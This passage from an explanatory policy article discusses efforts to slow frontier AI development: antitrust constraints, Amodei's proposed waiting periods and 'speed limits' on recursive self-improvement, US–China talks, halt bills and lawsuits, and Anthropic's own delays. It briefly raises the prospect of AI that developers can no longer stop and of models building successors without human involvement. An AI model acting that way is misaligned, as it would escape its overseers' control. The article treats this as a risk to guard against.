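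Companies can't count on a judge to excuse them because they meant well. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court answered that arguments against competition in a particular industry should go to Congress, which can grant an exemption.

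A company can still legally slow down by itself, and its rivals can generally follow its example as long as they haven't agreed to. A promise to slow down if the others do is legally riskier because it sounds a lot like an invitation to form a cartel. Yet that promise is the most useful thing a company could say in a stag hunt, where each company is better off slowing down only if the others do too.

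A waiver calls for caution because the leading companies would gain the most from an agreement that kept every company where it was, and Anthropic was ahead when it asked for one. A waiver could limit the companies to agreeing on tests, safeguards and waiting periods, and forbid them to discuss prices or customers. But a delay raises the value of existing models even if nobody discusses prices, so somebody outside the industry would have to judge whether each delay was worth it.

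Congress could avoid most of this by requiring every developer to slow down, so that they wouldn't need an agreement with each other. On November 30, Amodei outlined such a law in a sequel to his essay. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also set "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

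The main speed limit is a waiting period. A company that finishes a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Companies already use AI in many harmless parts of their research, such as writing code that filters data, but Amodei thinks no company should let a model build its successor without human involvement or understanding. He wanted a rule like this to give regulators a line they could enforce between the two.

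### Talks with China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so Amodei's third step was still necessary. Trump hosted Xi for a state visit in September. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for encouraging further cooperation with China and for moving to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline, together with the sharing of testing practices that Bessent expected, makes an accident less likely to turn into a war and may help both countries build safer systems, but neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI. IFP has recommended that the United States use its official AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which is roughly what the employees had asked for in July.

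Amodei wants to coordinate with China and keep export controls in place, and it may be hard to do both. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal on pacing that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use threats to get a deal. If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay behind, and chip restrictions would push it further back. A deal that let China catch up would defeat Amodei's purpose, since he wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". China might still accept second place if its leaders became frightened enough of losing control of AI, but so far they have shown more concern about other dangers.

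Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have proposed a more drastic agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research until developers can proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the proposal is about verifying compliance. The agreement would at least treat them more equally than Amodei's plan does, since neither would be allowed to win.

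### Attempts to force a halt

Some Americans tried to stop the race without waiting for China or the companies. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again asked for a pause and a ban.

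On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own statements about the danger. It's hard to argue that a product is reasonably safe after warning that it might threaten humanity. But if plaintiffs win cases by citing such warnings, executives will have a reason to say less about the risks, and the public has learned a lot from what they have said.

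Amodei rejects a halt, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". In his November essay he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build the technology first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever ceased to believe it could do so safely.

### What Anthropic did alone

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't separate serious issues from minor ones. Amodei said that no safety incident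 had caused the delay.

He called six weeks "very substantial", according to Lotz, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. If a typical lead is three months, Anthropic was willing to give up almost half of it. But Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two would make a great difference, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

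Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommended for a law, but he said Anthropic might lengthen its own period over time.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by the promise. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay disaster by a total of 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down to 50, but he changed the 50 to 85 after reading the new essay.

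Even 84 days is generous, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that Anthropic makes no progress while it waits. In fact, its researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose that research with the new model goes *x* times as fast as with the old one. A wait of W days then costs the company

W × (1 − 1/*x*)

days of research at the new speed. For each new model, that comes to:

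| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

METR found that AI nearly doubles the speed of improvement, but that figure probably reflects help from several generations of models, so one new model is likely to add less than a doubling. On these assumptions, Anthropic's promise delays it by a few days per model. The rule has more effect when it is most needed, because if a model speeds up research enormously, the wait delays Anthropic by nearly its full length. The wait also gives people time to test a model before they rely on it, which may be more valuable than the delay itself.

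Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He belongs to a camp called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued against it in November, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, criticized his case.

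The name SURA contains the best reply to the usual argument against stopping alone, which counts only the work that rivals would continue after one company stopped. If a leading company shut down its research and said it feared killing everyone, governments might take the danger much more seriously. But the effect could also fade in a few weeks, and the company would have lost its influence for nothing. Nobody knows which is more likely, since no leading company has tried it.

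### Did AI slow down?

Product releases did not obviously slow. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of a new frontier model. OpenAI followed about a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. These releases show that nobody was willing to hold back a finished model for long while competitors were selling theirs. They don't show that the promises were empty, because the companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September.

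Still, a company in a race can slow down to some extent. Altman said that OpenAI paused training its models after the July hacking. Anthropic delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and the training of the next. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

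Investors may be less of an obstacle than companies suppose. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before Amodei announced the six-week delay to its next model, and its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83. The Straits Times reported that they were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading could have many causes, but shareholders did not rush to sell.

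All of these delays were short enough for a company to avoid falling behind its rivals. The 14-day wait is especially revealing because Amodei had said how long he thought a wait should be, and chose a much shorter one when only Anthropic had to wait. He has said that Anthropic will postpone its next model again if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January.
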